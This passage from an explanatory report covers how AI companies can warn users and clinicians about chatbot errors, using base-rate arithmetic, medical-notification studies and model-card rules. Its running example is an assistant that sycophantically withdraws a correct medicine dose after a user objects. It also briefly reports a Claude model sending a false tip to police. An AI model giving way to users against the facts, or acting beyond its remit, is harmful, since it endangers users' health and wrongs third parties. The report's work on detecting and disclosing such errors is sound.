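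Nearly all of them (44) agreed that it had made them more aware of potential harms. Their rating of how often chatbots are correct fell slightly, from 4.07 out of 5 the week before to 3.87, while their overall trust hardly changed. Their behaviour changed less than their awareness. They challenged the chatbot, checked a fact or asked for sources after 10.8% of visible marks and 8.7% of hidden ones, which was not a significant difference. In the second week, they also reported doing several kinds of checking less often, although only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was significant.

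The extension may have given some users false reassurance. One felt more comfortable trusting replies without a mark, and another wrote, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." A company that introduces this kind of message has to explain that a reply without one may still be wrong.

The study had no control group. Participants could earn up to $40 for rating the marks, so they were probably more attentive than ordinary users would be.

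### Too many warnings, or none

The extension marked 43.9% of replies in the second week. When users rated a mark, they called it helpful about two-thirds of the time. This share was 80% for marks about health or legal advice but only 42% for marks about a chatbot presenting itself as human. Few people would keep reading a warning that appears on almost every other reply. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which describes tools for detecting manipulation by chatbots, notes that people get used to repeated warnings, although varying their appearance can slow this down.

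A better solution is to show fewer of them. Suppose users have 10 million conversations, one in 1,000 is about a dose, and one in ten of those users objects. If the assistant changes doses as often as assumed earlier, it would wrongly withdraw about 15 of them.

| When the warning appears | Warnings | Warnings for each wrongly withdrawn dose |
|---|---|---|
| In every conversation | 10,000,000 | 650,000 |
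| In every conversation about a dose | 10,000 | 650 |
| After the user objects to a dose | 1,000 | 65 |
| After the assistant then changes the dose | 24 | 1.6 |

The last option needs software that recognises a changed dose, which is easier than working out which dose is right. But the software would have to be very accurate, because wrongly flagging one conversation in 10,000 would add about 1,000 warnings to the 24.

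Showing no warning also has a downside, mainly for people who know the least about AI. In the baseline condition of the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, these people were the most trusting, so they are probably the least likely to check an answer unprompted. This is a good reason to warn everyone once, but not to repeat the warning in every conversation.

For the dose test, the company could show all users a card once, link it to a page with the full statement, and add a message whenever the assistant changes a dose after an objection: "The assistant has just changed this dose. Check it with a pharmacist before you take it." Nobody has tested this combination.

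### How to test a warning

Drug companies already test their labels and leaflets on readers. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires a study of how well consumers understand the proposed label for a nonprescription drug. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends how to run one. EU law requires leaflets to reflect consultations with patients, so that they are legible, clear and easy to use. Users in such a test have to find the information, understand it and act on it, according to *User test*, a presentation by Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency. The Croatian agency HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026) still refers companies to European guidance from 2006 and 2009.

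An AI company could adapt these methods in five steps.

1. Draft the warning from the full statement of the finding, and write down what readers should know and do after reading it.
2. Interview about ten people at a time. Ask them to restate the message in their own words and explain what they would do, then revise the text and try it on new people. DMP's *Readability testing and bridging*, from the Norwegian medicines agency, similarly recommends structured interviews with potential patients. Interviews can reveal mistakes that the writer would never think of. One person who read the cards by Zhou and colleagues took a privacy example to mean that the AI could retrieve a real patient's medical records.
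3. Set the pass marks before collecting any results, so that nobody can lower them afterwards.
4. Randomly assign a larger group to the new warning or the existing one, such as "AI can make mistakes". Besides answering questions, participants should read conversations in which the assistant keeps a correct dose, wrongly changes one or rightly corrects one. Under this warning they should check both kinds of change, because they can't tell which is wrong, and they shouldn't start checking every dose.
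5. Report the results separately by language and by numeracy, meaning how well people handle numbers.

For the dose notice, the pass marks could be:

| Question | Correct answer | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| When does the notice recommend checking a dose? | When the assistant changes it after an objection | 80% |
| What does "16 of every 1,000" count? | Test conversations in which the user objected | 80% |
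| What would you do about your own medicine today? | Anything except stopping it or changing the dose without advice | 98% |

The last mark is higher because a warning that leads someone to stop taking a necessary medicine could do them more harm than the assistant.

Test participants should be as varied as the users. An article in the market research magazine Quirk's quotes the FDA's advice to exclude as few people as possible from label studies, because anyone can buy over-the-counter medicines without seeing a professional. People can also use chatbots without seeing a professional. Pink Sheet's *Label Comprehension Guidance May Improve Switch Outlook* reports that an FDA social scientist wants studies to include people with low literacy. Online panels, which most of the experiments above used, tend to leave them out.

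An AI company should test the warning separately in every major language, because a phrase such as "withdrew a correct dose" could easily become ambiguous in translation. European practice is a poor model for this. According to Pink Sheet's *Package Leaflet Information*, a company has to consult patients in only one language, although the leaflet must be legible in all of them.

### How many readers to test

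To estimate a success rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the company needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

readers. If it expects 80% to answer correctly and wants a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or 246 readers.

If 80% of the 246 readers pass, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 85%. To be confident that the true rate is at least 80%, a company needs 210 correct answers (85%), which puts the bottom of the interval just at 80%. The warning meets the 98% mark only if no reader says they would stop their medicine. If even one of the 246 does, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, which is over the 2% limit.

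The 246 readers are enough for a precise overall result, but not for precise results for each group. If only 50 of them have low numeracy, the margin of error for that group is about 11 points. To get equally precise results for two levels of numeracy in two languages, the company would need four groups of 246, or 984 people. To compare the new warning with the existing one, it needs about 290 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% correct.

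Leaflet tests are much smaller. Under the 2009 European guideline, a leaflet passes if 16 of 20 people can find and understand each piece of information, but that result is compatible with a true rate from 58% to 92%. Twenty people are enough to discover that a sentence confuses readers, but too few to show that most users will understand it.

None of these tests can measure how quickly people stop noticing a warning, because participants see it only once. A month after launch, the company could ask a random sample of users the same questions and check whether those who saw a message about a changed dose contacted a pharmacist.

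## Telling one person that their conversation was flagged

A notice to one person concerns something that may already have happened to them, whereas a warning to all users describes what the assistant tends to do. The company often has no evidence for the notice except a flag, so it has to know what share of its flags are correct.

Suppose a detector searches 1,300,000 conversations about medicines for the 1,000 in which the assistant talked the user out of a correct dose. The detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 950 of these. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it also flags 1,299 of the 1,299,000 other conversations.

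| | Withdrew a correct dose | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 1,299 | 2,249 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 1,297,701 | 1,297,751 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,299,000 | 1,300,000 |

The positive predictive value is 950/2,249, or 42%. If the company wrote to everyone with a flagged conversation, more than half of the notices would be false alarms, although the detector wrongly flags only one ordinary conversation in 1,000. There are simply far more ordinary conversations than true cases. A slightly worse detector would make most notices wrong:

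| Specificity | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share that are right | Wrong flags for each right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 950 | 130 | 88% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 950 | 1,299 | 42% | 1.4 |
| 99% | 950 | 12,990 | 7% | 14 |

The detector in the middle row sorts 1,298,651 of the 1,300,000 conversations correctly, so the company could truthfully call it "99.9% accurate". But a detector that never flagged anything would be right slightly more often (99.92%) and would find no cases.

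Evaluators can correct a population rate for wrong flags, but the correction doesn't show which 950 of the 2,249 flagged people received bad advice. The detector's scores may help. Suppose 500 of the flags have high scores, and 450 of these are correct (90%). The remaining 1,749 flags then include 500 correct ones (29%). Quoting the overall rate of 42% to everyone would understate the chance of bad advice for people whose flags have high scores and overstate it for the rest.

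A reviewer can also read the flagged conversations. If she confirms 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, 920 flags remain, of which 855 (93%) are correct. But 95 people who received bad advice won't hear about it because she rejected their flags. This calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is optimistic, since a conversation that the detector misclassifies may well be hard for a person to judge too.

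### Doing the calculation for the reader

Few people can work out the 42% themselves. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes two common errors. One is to confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, and so assume that if a detector catches 95% of real cases, 95% of the cases it flags are real. The other is to ignore the base rate and treat a positive result as almost certainly correct even when the condition is rare.

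With percentages, the calculation needs Bayes' theorem:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

For the detector above, this is (0.95 × 0.00077)/(0.95 × 0.00077 + 0.001 × 0.99923), or 0.42. With counts from a single group of conversations, it is 950/(950 + 1,299). These counts are natural frequencies in the strict sense. They are easier to use because they already include the base rate (the 950 is small because true cases are rare), so the reader doesn't have to multiply by it.

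Experiments consistently favour natural frequencies over percentages for Bayesian reasoning tasks like this one, although frequencies have no general advantage for stating a single rate. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people answered correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students gave correct answers 7% of the time with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. Managers also improved, from 19.7% to 38.8%, in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*.

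Even so, most people in all these experiments got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many participants turned the counts back into percentages and then got lost in the harder calculation, probably because they had been taught to work that way at school. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) reports a trial with 329 students in which 36.2% answered correctly with natural frequencies. The most common mistake was still to give the sensitivity as the answer. When a second test also came back positive, only 4.9% could work out the new chance. A format based on odds raised this to 10.6%.

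The company should calculate what share of flagged conversations contain the mistake and put the result in the notice: "About 4 in 10 of the conversations we flag contain this mistake." Readers shouldn't have to work this out from the sensitivity and specificity, however those are presented. The full table should go on a linked page for anyone who wants to check the result.

### Prenatal tests that were usually wrong

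Pregnant women have received results like these for years from non-invasive prenatal screening, which uses a sample of the mother's blood to look for chromosomal conditions in the foetus. About 90% of positive results for Down syndrome are right, according to US Food and Drug Administration figures in FDA Law Blog's *FDA issues safety warning regarding non invasive prenatal testing* (2022). Companies then added tests for much rarer conditions. Kliff and Bhatia calculated that positive results for microdeletions (small missing pieces of a chromosome) were wrong about 85% of the time in their New York Times investigation, *When They Warn of Rare Disorders, These Prenatal Tests Are Usually Wrong*.

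Rarity alone can produce a gap of this size. If one conversation in 100 were a true case, 91% of the flags from the detector above would be right. If only one in 5,000 were, 16% of the same detector's flags would be right. A company that extends a good detector to a rarer behaviour should therefore expect most of the new flags to be wrong, and shouldn't reuse the old notice.

Aleteia's *New York Times study finds some prenatal testing incorrect* (2022) reports that the Times interviewed 14 people who had received false positives on prenatal screening tests. Eight said nobody had told them that a false positive was possible, and five recalled that their doctor had treated the result as definitive. The group is small, and the reporters chose them because their results had been wrong, but the consequences could be serious. The FDA's April 2022 safety communication, *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal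 Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022), says the agency knew of people who had ended pregnancies after a positive screening result without a confirmatory test.

A positive result can also be correct and still mislead. FDA's *Inappropriate interpretation of results may lead to potentially improper medical decisions* explains that the prenatal test sometimes detects a real abnormality in the placenta when the foetus is healthy. Similarly, the software may correctly flag that the assistant gave a wrong dose, but the user may have been a novelist writing a poisoning scene or a nurse testing the assistant. Only the user knows why they asked, which is a good reason to let them see what the software flagged.

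After a positive prenatal screen, a doctor can offer a diagnostic test that largely establishes whether the condition is present. Most flags about AI conversations can't be checked this way. A pharmacist can check a flagged medicine dose, but it may be impossible to confirm a flag about flattery or a distorted belief. A company should hesitate before sending an alarming message that its reader can't check.

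### Results that patients see before their doctors do

Since April 2021, US hospitals have generally released test results to patients online as soon as they are ready, so patients often read them alone. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of patients reading their results online. In one study of 44,000 cancer patients, the typical time patients took to open a result after its release fell from 77 hours to about 6. By 2022, patients saw three-quarters of the laboratory results before their clinicians did.

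Patients sometimes miss abnormal test results and sometimes mistake good results for bad ones. In an experiment with 1,817 adults, only 51% of those shown a standard table recognised that a moderately raised blood sugar result was outside the normal range. When researchers showed 24 people a graph with an out-of-range potassium value, only two said they would seek urgent follow-up. Other people assumed that a high level of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, was bad news, and one patient wasn't sure whether "positive" was good or bad.

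van der Mee and colleagues are more optimistic about the basic task. In all ten studies in their review that tested it, people could tell which results were out of range, though the review didn't include the experiment with 1,817 adults. They agree that people misjudge how serious a slightly abnormal result is. People were most satisfied with a horizontal bar divided into coloured blocks, and understood it better with text or a personal goal range. Adding a line labelled "many doctors are not concerned until here" helped them judge slightly abnormal results and made them less likely to want to contact a doctor. None of the displays changed how people saw extreme results.

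More detail didn't always help. Lustria and colleagues report that people understood less when a display had several overlapping ranges, and that they found red blocks discouraging. In one study, a bar made low-risk results look more serious than a spoken explanation did.

A flag has no normal range, so a coloured bar would be of little use. But a sentence can serve the same purpose as the line about when doctors become concerned: "This matters only if you changed how you take the medicine." Many recipients could tell from this sentence that the flag doesn't affect them.

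Patients also wanted to know whether a professional had looked at their result. They logged in repeatedly and sent messages to find out, and some suggested adding a tick once the doctor had reviewed it. In one hospital, 17.4% of the results that patients viewed led to a message within a day, and adding educational material didn't meaningfully reduce this. At that rate, 2,249 notices would lead to about 390 replies. Nobody knows whether chatbot users would reply as often, but a company that sends notices needs people to answer the replies.

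### Worry and preference

Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 patients and carers at four US medical centres. About 96% wanted test results as soon as they were available, even before a clinician had seen them, and the share was almost the same among people whose latest results were abnormal. Only 7.5% said they felt more worried after looking, though this rose to about 16% among people with abnormal results.

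Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026) found even less worry in a newer survey, *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*. They questioned 13,898 patients soon after an appointment and used hospital records to confirm that the patients had opened their results. While waiting, 28% had felt at least somewhat anxious. After viewing the results, 4.6% felt more anxious. Anxiety was more likely to increase in people who had been more anxious beforehand and in people whose tests could diagnose cancer. Of those who felt more anxious, 79.5% still planned to open their next results immediately.

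Both surveys had response rates below 20%, and the patients were mostly older, white and English-speaking. The averages also hide some patients' distress. *Direct Release of Test Results to Patients Increases Patient Engagement* describes a woman who received an abnormal cervical smear result on a Friday evening and believed she had cancer until her clinician could reassure her on Monday.

We can't infer from the patients' answers that 96% of chatbot users want to hear about every flag. The patients knew they had taken a test, and 92% of those in the earlier survey said that a nurse or doctor had explained the reason for it. Many were already worried, and a result could end their wait and relieve their uncertainty. Someone who asked a chatbot about a medicine three weeks ago isn't waiting for anything, so a notice would create uncertainty instead.

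### The breast density trial in Queensland

A better comparison is a letter that tells people something they never asked about. Between 30% and 50% of women of screening age have dense breasts, which raise the risk of cancer and make it harder to see on a mammogram. Some countries require screening services to tell women if they have dense breasts. Nickel, Ormiston-Smith and colleagues, in *Impact of population based breast density notification* (2025), tested the effect of telling them in Queensland's screening programme. They randomly assigned 3,107 women with dense breasts to three groups. The first received the usual results letter, which didn't mention density. The other two were also told that they had dense breasts, one with written information and the other with a link to a video.

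Eight weeks after screening, the researchers asked the women how they felt and what they planned to do. The analysis covered 2,401 of them. The percentages for feelings and doctor's visits come from the journal's summary, BMJ Group's *Telling women as part of mammography screening that they have dense breasts*.

| | Not told | Told, written information | Told, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt anxious | 18.0% | 20.8% | 20.5% |
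| Felt confused about what to do | 2.7% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Planned to discuss the results with their doctor | 12.9% | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| Did not plan extra screening | 91.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% |

The written notice increased confusion more than anxiety, although much of the debate about such letters is about anxiety. For every 1,000 women, it left about 28 more feeling anxious, 88 more feeling confused and 99 more planning to talk to their doctor. The notified women didn't feel better informed, and those who received the video had lower odds of feeling informed than women who had been told nothing (odds ratio 0.80; 0.66 to 0.97).

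According to the University of Sydney's *Breast density notification increases levels of confusion* (2025), general practitioners have few evidence-based options to offer these women, and most of the suggested ones cost the patient money. The wording probably wasn't the main problem. Notification also increased anxiety and confusion in an earlier online trial, *Australian Women's Intentions and Psychological Outcomes Related to Breast Density Notification*, and simpler language made no substantial difference. However, 90% of those participants had adequate health literacy, so plain language might help other groups more.

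The trial measured women's feelings and plans, not whether notification led to earlier diagnosis, so these results don't prove that women are better off not knowing. Gram, Hudson and colleagues (2026), in *Psychosocial Impact of Breast Density Notification Through Breast Cancer Screening*, interviewed 19 women from the trial who had said their letter made them anxious. All described feeling alarmed at first, and all were glad to have been told. One recalled thinking that she had cancer and was going to die. *Consumer perspective on breast density notification in Australia*, a position statement, argues that women need this information to make their own decisions and asks for clear guidance for health professionals.

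The letters at least described the women's breasts correctly, whereas a notice based on a flag may be wrong as well as confusing. A company that sends one without a clear next step should expect at least some of the same confusion, and pharmacists and doctors will have to deal with it.

### Uncertain genetic results

Genetics laboratories regularly send people reports of gene changes when nobody can yet tell whether the changes cause disease. The laboratories call such a change a variant of uncertain significance. Under US professional guidelines from 2015, doctors shouldn't use these variants to make clinical decisions.

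Some patients and doctors seem to act on genetic test results even when they are uncertain. Kurian and colleagues surveyed women with breast cancer and their surgeons for *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making for Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (2017). Among women at average risk of carrying a harmful variant, about half of those with an uncertain result had both breasts removed. Some would have chosen this without the test. But half of the surgeons who treated fewer patients, and about a quarter of those who treated more, said they managed uncertain variants in the BRCA genes as if they were harmful.

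The label "uncertain" evidently isn't enough to stop people from acting, so a notice about a flag should also say what not to do, such as "Don't stop taking the medicine because of this message."

When later evidence resolves these uncertain variants, it usually shows that they are harmless. Mersch and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Variant Reclassification Following Hereditary Cancer Genetic Testing*, studied the records of 1.45 million people tested by one US laboratory. The laboratory had reclassified about 8% of its distinct uncertain variants, about nine in ten of them to "benign" or "likely benign". Because many people shared the same variants, this changed about a quarter of the uncertain results that patients had received. The laboratory issued nearly 60,000 amended reports over ten years.

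A laboratory normally sends an amended report to the doctor who ordered the test, who may have retired or lost touch with the patient. An AI company can write directly to the user's account, so it has less excuse for not correcting a mistake. To do so, it needs to record who received each notice and which version of the detector produced the flag. Suppose the company improves the detector's specificity from 99.9% to 99.99% and runs the new version on the same conversations. If the new version wrongly flags only conversations that the old one also wrongly flagged, it will clear 1,169 of the 1,299 wrong flags. All 1,169 people should receive a correction in the same place as the original notice, with an equally prominent subject line.

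### Deciding whether to send a notice

To decide which flags justify the notices that the attorneys general asked for, a company can compare the good that a correct notice does (B) with the harm that a false alarm does (H). If p is the chance that the flag is right, sending the notice does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H/(B + H)

If a correct notice does four times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The detector whose flags are right 42% of the time passes, and the one whose flags are right 7% of the time fails. The 7% detector produces about 14 false alarms for each true case, so it would pass only if a correct notice did about 14 times as much good as a false alarm does harm.

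Nobody can measure B and H precisely, but to estimate them the company has to consider what the reader could still do. A person taking half the correct dose of a heart medicine can avoid serious harm by making one phone call, so even a 10% chance that the flag is right may justify a notice. If the assistant overpraised an essay that a student handed in last spring, a notice has almost no benefit even if the flag is certainly right.

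The threshold for sending a notice also depends on its wording. A false alarm that leads someone to call a pharmacist wastes a few minutes, but one that leads them to stop taking a medicine can be dangerous. A company that writes a clearer notice can therefore justify sending it when the flag is less likely to be correct.

### Quoting the conversation

Users need to know which conversation the notice is about. A date may be enough for someone who uses a chatbot once a month, but not for someone who has 20 conversations a week. Quoting the relevant lines identifies the conversation and also lets the user spot a false alarm. If the lines mention a dose of medicine, for example, the user can compare it with the label on the box, which the detector has no access to.

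However, someone who skims a notice that quotes the bad advice might remember the wrong dose and forget that it was wrong. Other people might also read the notice. A partner, parent or employer who sees an email or a message on a locked phone can learn that the user asked about an antidepressant, an abortion or a violent relationship. It is safest to show only "You have a message about an earlier conversation" in the preview and put the details behind a sign-in. The quoted lines should be clearly labelled there, for example with "This dose may be wrong."

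Users will also learn from the notice that the company searches conversations. Some will find this more disturbing than the possible mistake, so the company should tell them plainly whether software or a person read their conversation. If only software did, the company can offer a human review. Having staff read every flagged conversation would give more certainty, but in the invented case it would mean opening the private conversations of 1,299 people with whom the assistant had not made this mistake.

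### People in distress

A standard notice could harm some of the people who most need help. If a chatbot has encouraged someone's belief that a company is watching him, a message that the company's system has flagged his conversation would seem to confirm it. Someone who has been talking about suicide might read a notice about "harmful content" as an accusation, or as a sign that the police are coming.

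In the medical surveys, patients who were already anxious were the most likely to feel worse after seeing their results, which is some reason for caution here. The surveys don't show how people in a mental health crisis react to a notice about a chatbot, and no experiment seems to either. Until one does, companies should keep these flags out of the automatic system. Clinicians should write the messages, which should offer support in the reader's own country, avoid words like "flagged" and "detected", and not argue with the person's beliefs.

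The attorneys general asked companies to publish a protocol for when they would report conversations about self-harm, violence or illegal drugs to parents, police or mental health professionals. If a company has such a protocol, its notice to the user should say whether the company has contacted anyone else, since this may be the first thing the user wants to know.

### At once, or when the finding is firmer

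The main reason to write immediately is that the person may still be acting on the advice. If the advice was wrong about a medicine taken twice a day, they will take about 14 wrong doses during a week's review. Patients also say that they want to decide when to look. And a company that is allowed to wait until it is sure has a motive to keep delaying the notice, because sending one means admitting that its product may have failed.

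Waiting also has merits, because a review can prevent hundreds of false alarms. The Queensland trial suggests that people gain little from a notice if nobody can tell them what to do, and some patients want to hear serious news from a person before they see it on a screen. Petrovskaya, Karpman and colleagues (2023), in *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results*, found that timing was a particularly important question in the 27 articles they reviewed. They ask hospitals to consider their own patients and technology instead of recommending one rule. At one Dutch hospital, patients could choose a delay, and most chose one day. An AI company could similarly ask users in advance whether they want to hear about uncertain flags.

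The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows that a long delay can build up before a company knows it has anything to report. Anthropic took until late September to detect what its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A promise to notify people within 24 hours of detection would have allowed almost all of that delay. Companies therefore need one time limit for checking conversations and another for notifying people after finding something. The notice should say when the conversation took place and when the company detected the problem, so that readers can see how long they have been at risk.

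For medicine doses, the 42% detector is good enough that the company can write to people at once, as long as the notice only requests a phone call. With the 7% detector, the company should review the flags first, but within a fixed time, such as two days. If a flag requires no urgent action, the company can send the notice on a weekday morning, when someone is available to answer questions. A notice about a possible overdose shouldn't wait for a weekday, and it should include a number that people can call at any hour.

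### A model notice and a faulty one

For the 42% detector, the company could send this message inside the user's account:

> Please check a medicine dose from your conversation on 1 December, because the assistant may have talked you out of a correct one. You can read that part of the conversation here. Our software picked out the conversation on 2 December, and nobody at the company has read it. About 4 in 10 of the conversations that the software picks out contain this mistake, and about 6 in 10 do not. This matters only if you take the medicine or give it to someone else. If you do, check the dose with a pharmacist. Don't stop or change the medicine because of this message. If anyone has already taken a different dose, call a pharmacist or a poison centre now. If they feel unwell, call the emergency services. If you think we are wrong, or would like our pharmacist to read the conversation,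 reply to this message and a person will answer within one working day. If we find that this was a false alarm, we will tell you here.

Nobody has tested this text, so a company should first try it on readers, as it would a general warning, and check that almost nobody would stop taking a medicine after reading it. The text should also give the phone numbers for a poison centre and the emergency services in the user's country.

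The same flag could also produce this email:

> Safety alert: harmful content detected
>
> Our 99.9% accurate safety system has determined that you were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic output, which may have affected your medication. We take your safety very seriously and have since improved our models. Please use caution when relying on AI. This mailbox is not monitored.

The 99.9% is technically correct, but most readers will take it as the chance that they received bad advice, which is 42%. "Has determined" presents a possible mistake as a fact. "Sycophantic output" is regulators' language and means little to someone who asked about a tablet. The email doesn't identify or date the conversation, so a person who takes four medicines can't tell which one to check. It also arrives outside the account, where anyone who shares the inbox can read it. Worst of all, it links the problem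 to the reader's medication but gives no instruction except to be careful with AI. A frightened reader could easily decide that being careful means stopping the tablets.

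## Reporting to clinicians

Many people who get a notice about a medicine dose will take it to a pharmacist or doctor, who must work out what it means for that patient. Clinicians also use AI tools in their own work. A pharmacist may therefore receive a finding about an assistant both as an adviser to patients and as a user of the assistant, and she needs different information in each role.

A clinician who uses an AI assistant to treat patients has to decide how far to rely on it. She needs to know how often it fails in her hospital, for which patients, how serious the mistakes are and which check would catch them. When a patient has used a chatbot at home, she probably hasn't seen the conversation, so she needs to know which mistake to ask about. For example, she might ask, "Did the chatbot change its answer about your tablets after you disagreed?"

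### Clinicians' estimates of probability

It is tempting to give clinicians a detector's sensitivity and specificity and leave the rest to them, since they learned about both in training. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* suggests that this would go badly. The researchers asked 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care how likely a disease was before and after a test. These are the median answers after a positive result in three of the scenarios:

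| Disease and test | Practitioners' estimate | Range supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, stress test | 70% | 2–11% |

Practitioners also overestimated the chance of disease before any test, so part of the error came from the base rate they started with.

*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same pattern among 414 family doctors in Istanbul, whose estimates were too high in all six scenarios. The doctors also answered an abstract question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that finds every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. A positive result in that case is right about 2% of the time, but the doctors' estimate was 95%.

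Both studies used hypothetical patients, and a doctor can choose a sensible next step without knowing the exact probability. Breast-imaging categories work partly because each comes with a recommended action. But clinicians have no set response to a chatbot company's flags, and they know much less about how common the behaviour is than about how common pneumonia is. A report should give clinicians the calculated probability, such as "about 4 in 10 of these flags are right", as it would for patients.

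### The model facts label

In March 2020, researchers at Duke University published the "Model Facts" label, a one-page template for describing an AI tool to its users in hospitals. The first label described Sepsis Watch, a model that predicts sepsis, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. The right-hand column shows what a hospital could write about the assistant from the dose test.

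| Part of the label | What it contains | Invented entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Name, hospital, version and dates | Medicines assistant, version 1 |
| Summary | What the model does and who built it | Answers staff questions about doses |
| Mechanism | Output, intended patients, inputs and training data | Uses only what staff type, not the patient's record |
| Validation and performance | How common the outcome is, and accuracy in local and outside tests | Failure rate in this hospital's own test |
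| Uses and directions | When and how to use the model | For a first answer, with a pharmacist making the decision |
| Warnings | Unsuitable uses, and when to stop using the model | Not for children's doses |
| Other information | Publications and a contact | The pharmacy's safety lead |

The warnings are the most useful part for a busy clinician because they describe situations she can recognise. The performance figures are harder to use because they measure how well the model predicts, while a pharmacist needs to know what happens when she questions an answer.

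Later model cards are longer. The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health-record software, created a list of 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools. Its guide *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets out the regulation, which sorts them into nine groups:

| Group | Number | What the developer discloses |
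|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid, and what its output means |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Who is in the training data, and whether they resemble the intended patients |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to make the output fair and reduce bias |
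| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, how, and on which patients |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in the developer's data and in outside data, and any studies of outcomes |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors accuracy and fairness, and local results |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

A developer could state that some of this information, including the external validation, was not available, so a complete card could still omit how the tool performed in any hospital except the one where the developer built it. The attributes also describe the tool more than they help a clinician decide what to do about a doubtful output.

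King & Spalding's *FDA releases draft guidance on submission recommendations for AI-enabled device software functions* lists 14 kinds of information that the FDA has proposed for the labelling of AI-enabled medical devices. They include a statement that the device uses AI, its inputs and outputs, how much it automates, its development data, its performance and all known limitations. The FDA also wants any information that puts an output in context, which could include its uncertainty, and a reading level that suits the intended user. Its draft includes an example model card.

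### Who opens a model card

ONC concluded that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This is plausible, since few people in other studies opened a link to definitions. But some commenters on ONC's plan to drop the cards argued that the cards were mainly for other readers, such as the teams that buy AI tools, approve them and investigate when something goes wrong.

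Both points can be true, and together they suggest writing two documents. A committee that decides whether to install the assistant needs the full card and has time to read it, while a pharmacist handling a prescription needs one or two sentences on the screen where the assistant answers. Data on how often clinicians open a card also can't show whether the card helps the clinicians who read it. Nobody seems to have tested in an experiment whether clinicians who read a model card understand the tool better or make better decisions with it.

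### US rules in late 2026

Since 1 January 2025, companies that supply predictive tools with certified health-record software have had to disclose the 31 attributes. This requirement is about to end under ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also known as HTI-5. ONC published the rule on 28 October. Most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

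Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to show the attributes to clinicians, keep them up to date or carry out the risk management that certification required for these tools. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The proposed version of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would have removed 34. ONC kept many of the criteria it had planned to drop, but it still removed the model card requirement.

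According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the removal. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

The FDA may not fill the gap. Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside its review of devices. Its advice on labelling, in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a draft from January 2025 and will not be binding even when final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finalising this advice a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, along with drafting advice on generative AI. Its work on generative AI devices had reached only the discussion-paper stage in August,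 when the FDA (2026) sought views on how to assess their risks and monitor them after sale.

A hospital can still ask for a card. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requesting them again with each update. It also advises hospitals to record how often staff override a tool. It gives the example of a Texas pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, in which AI approved 62% of requests for treatment. After clinicians reviewed the rest, the share rose to 84%. They had therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which a card written before the pilot could not have shown.

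The 31 attributes never applied to a consumer chatbot on a patient's phone, so the clinician has had no federal label to rely on in her second role.

### Experiments with clinicians and AI confidence

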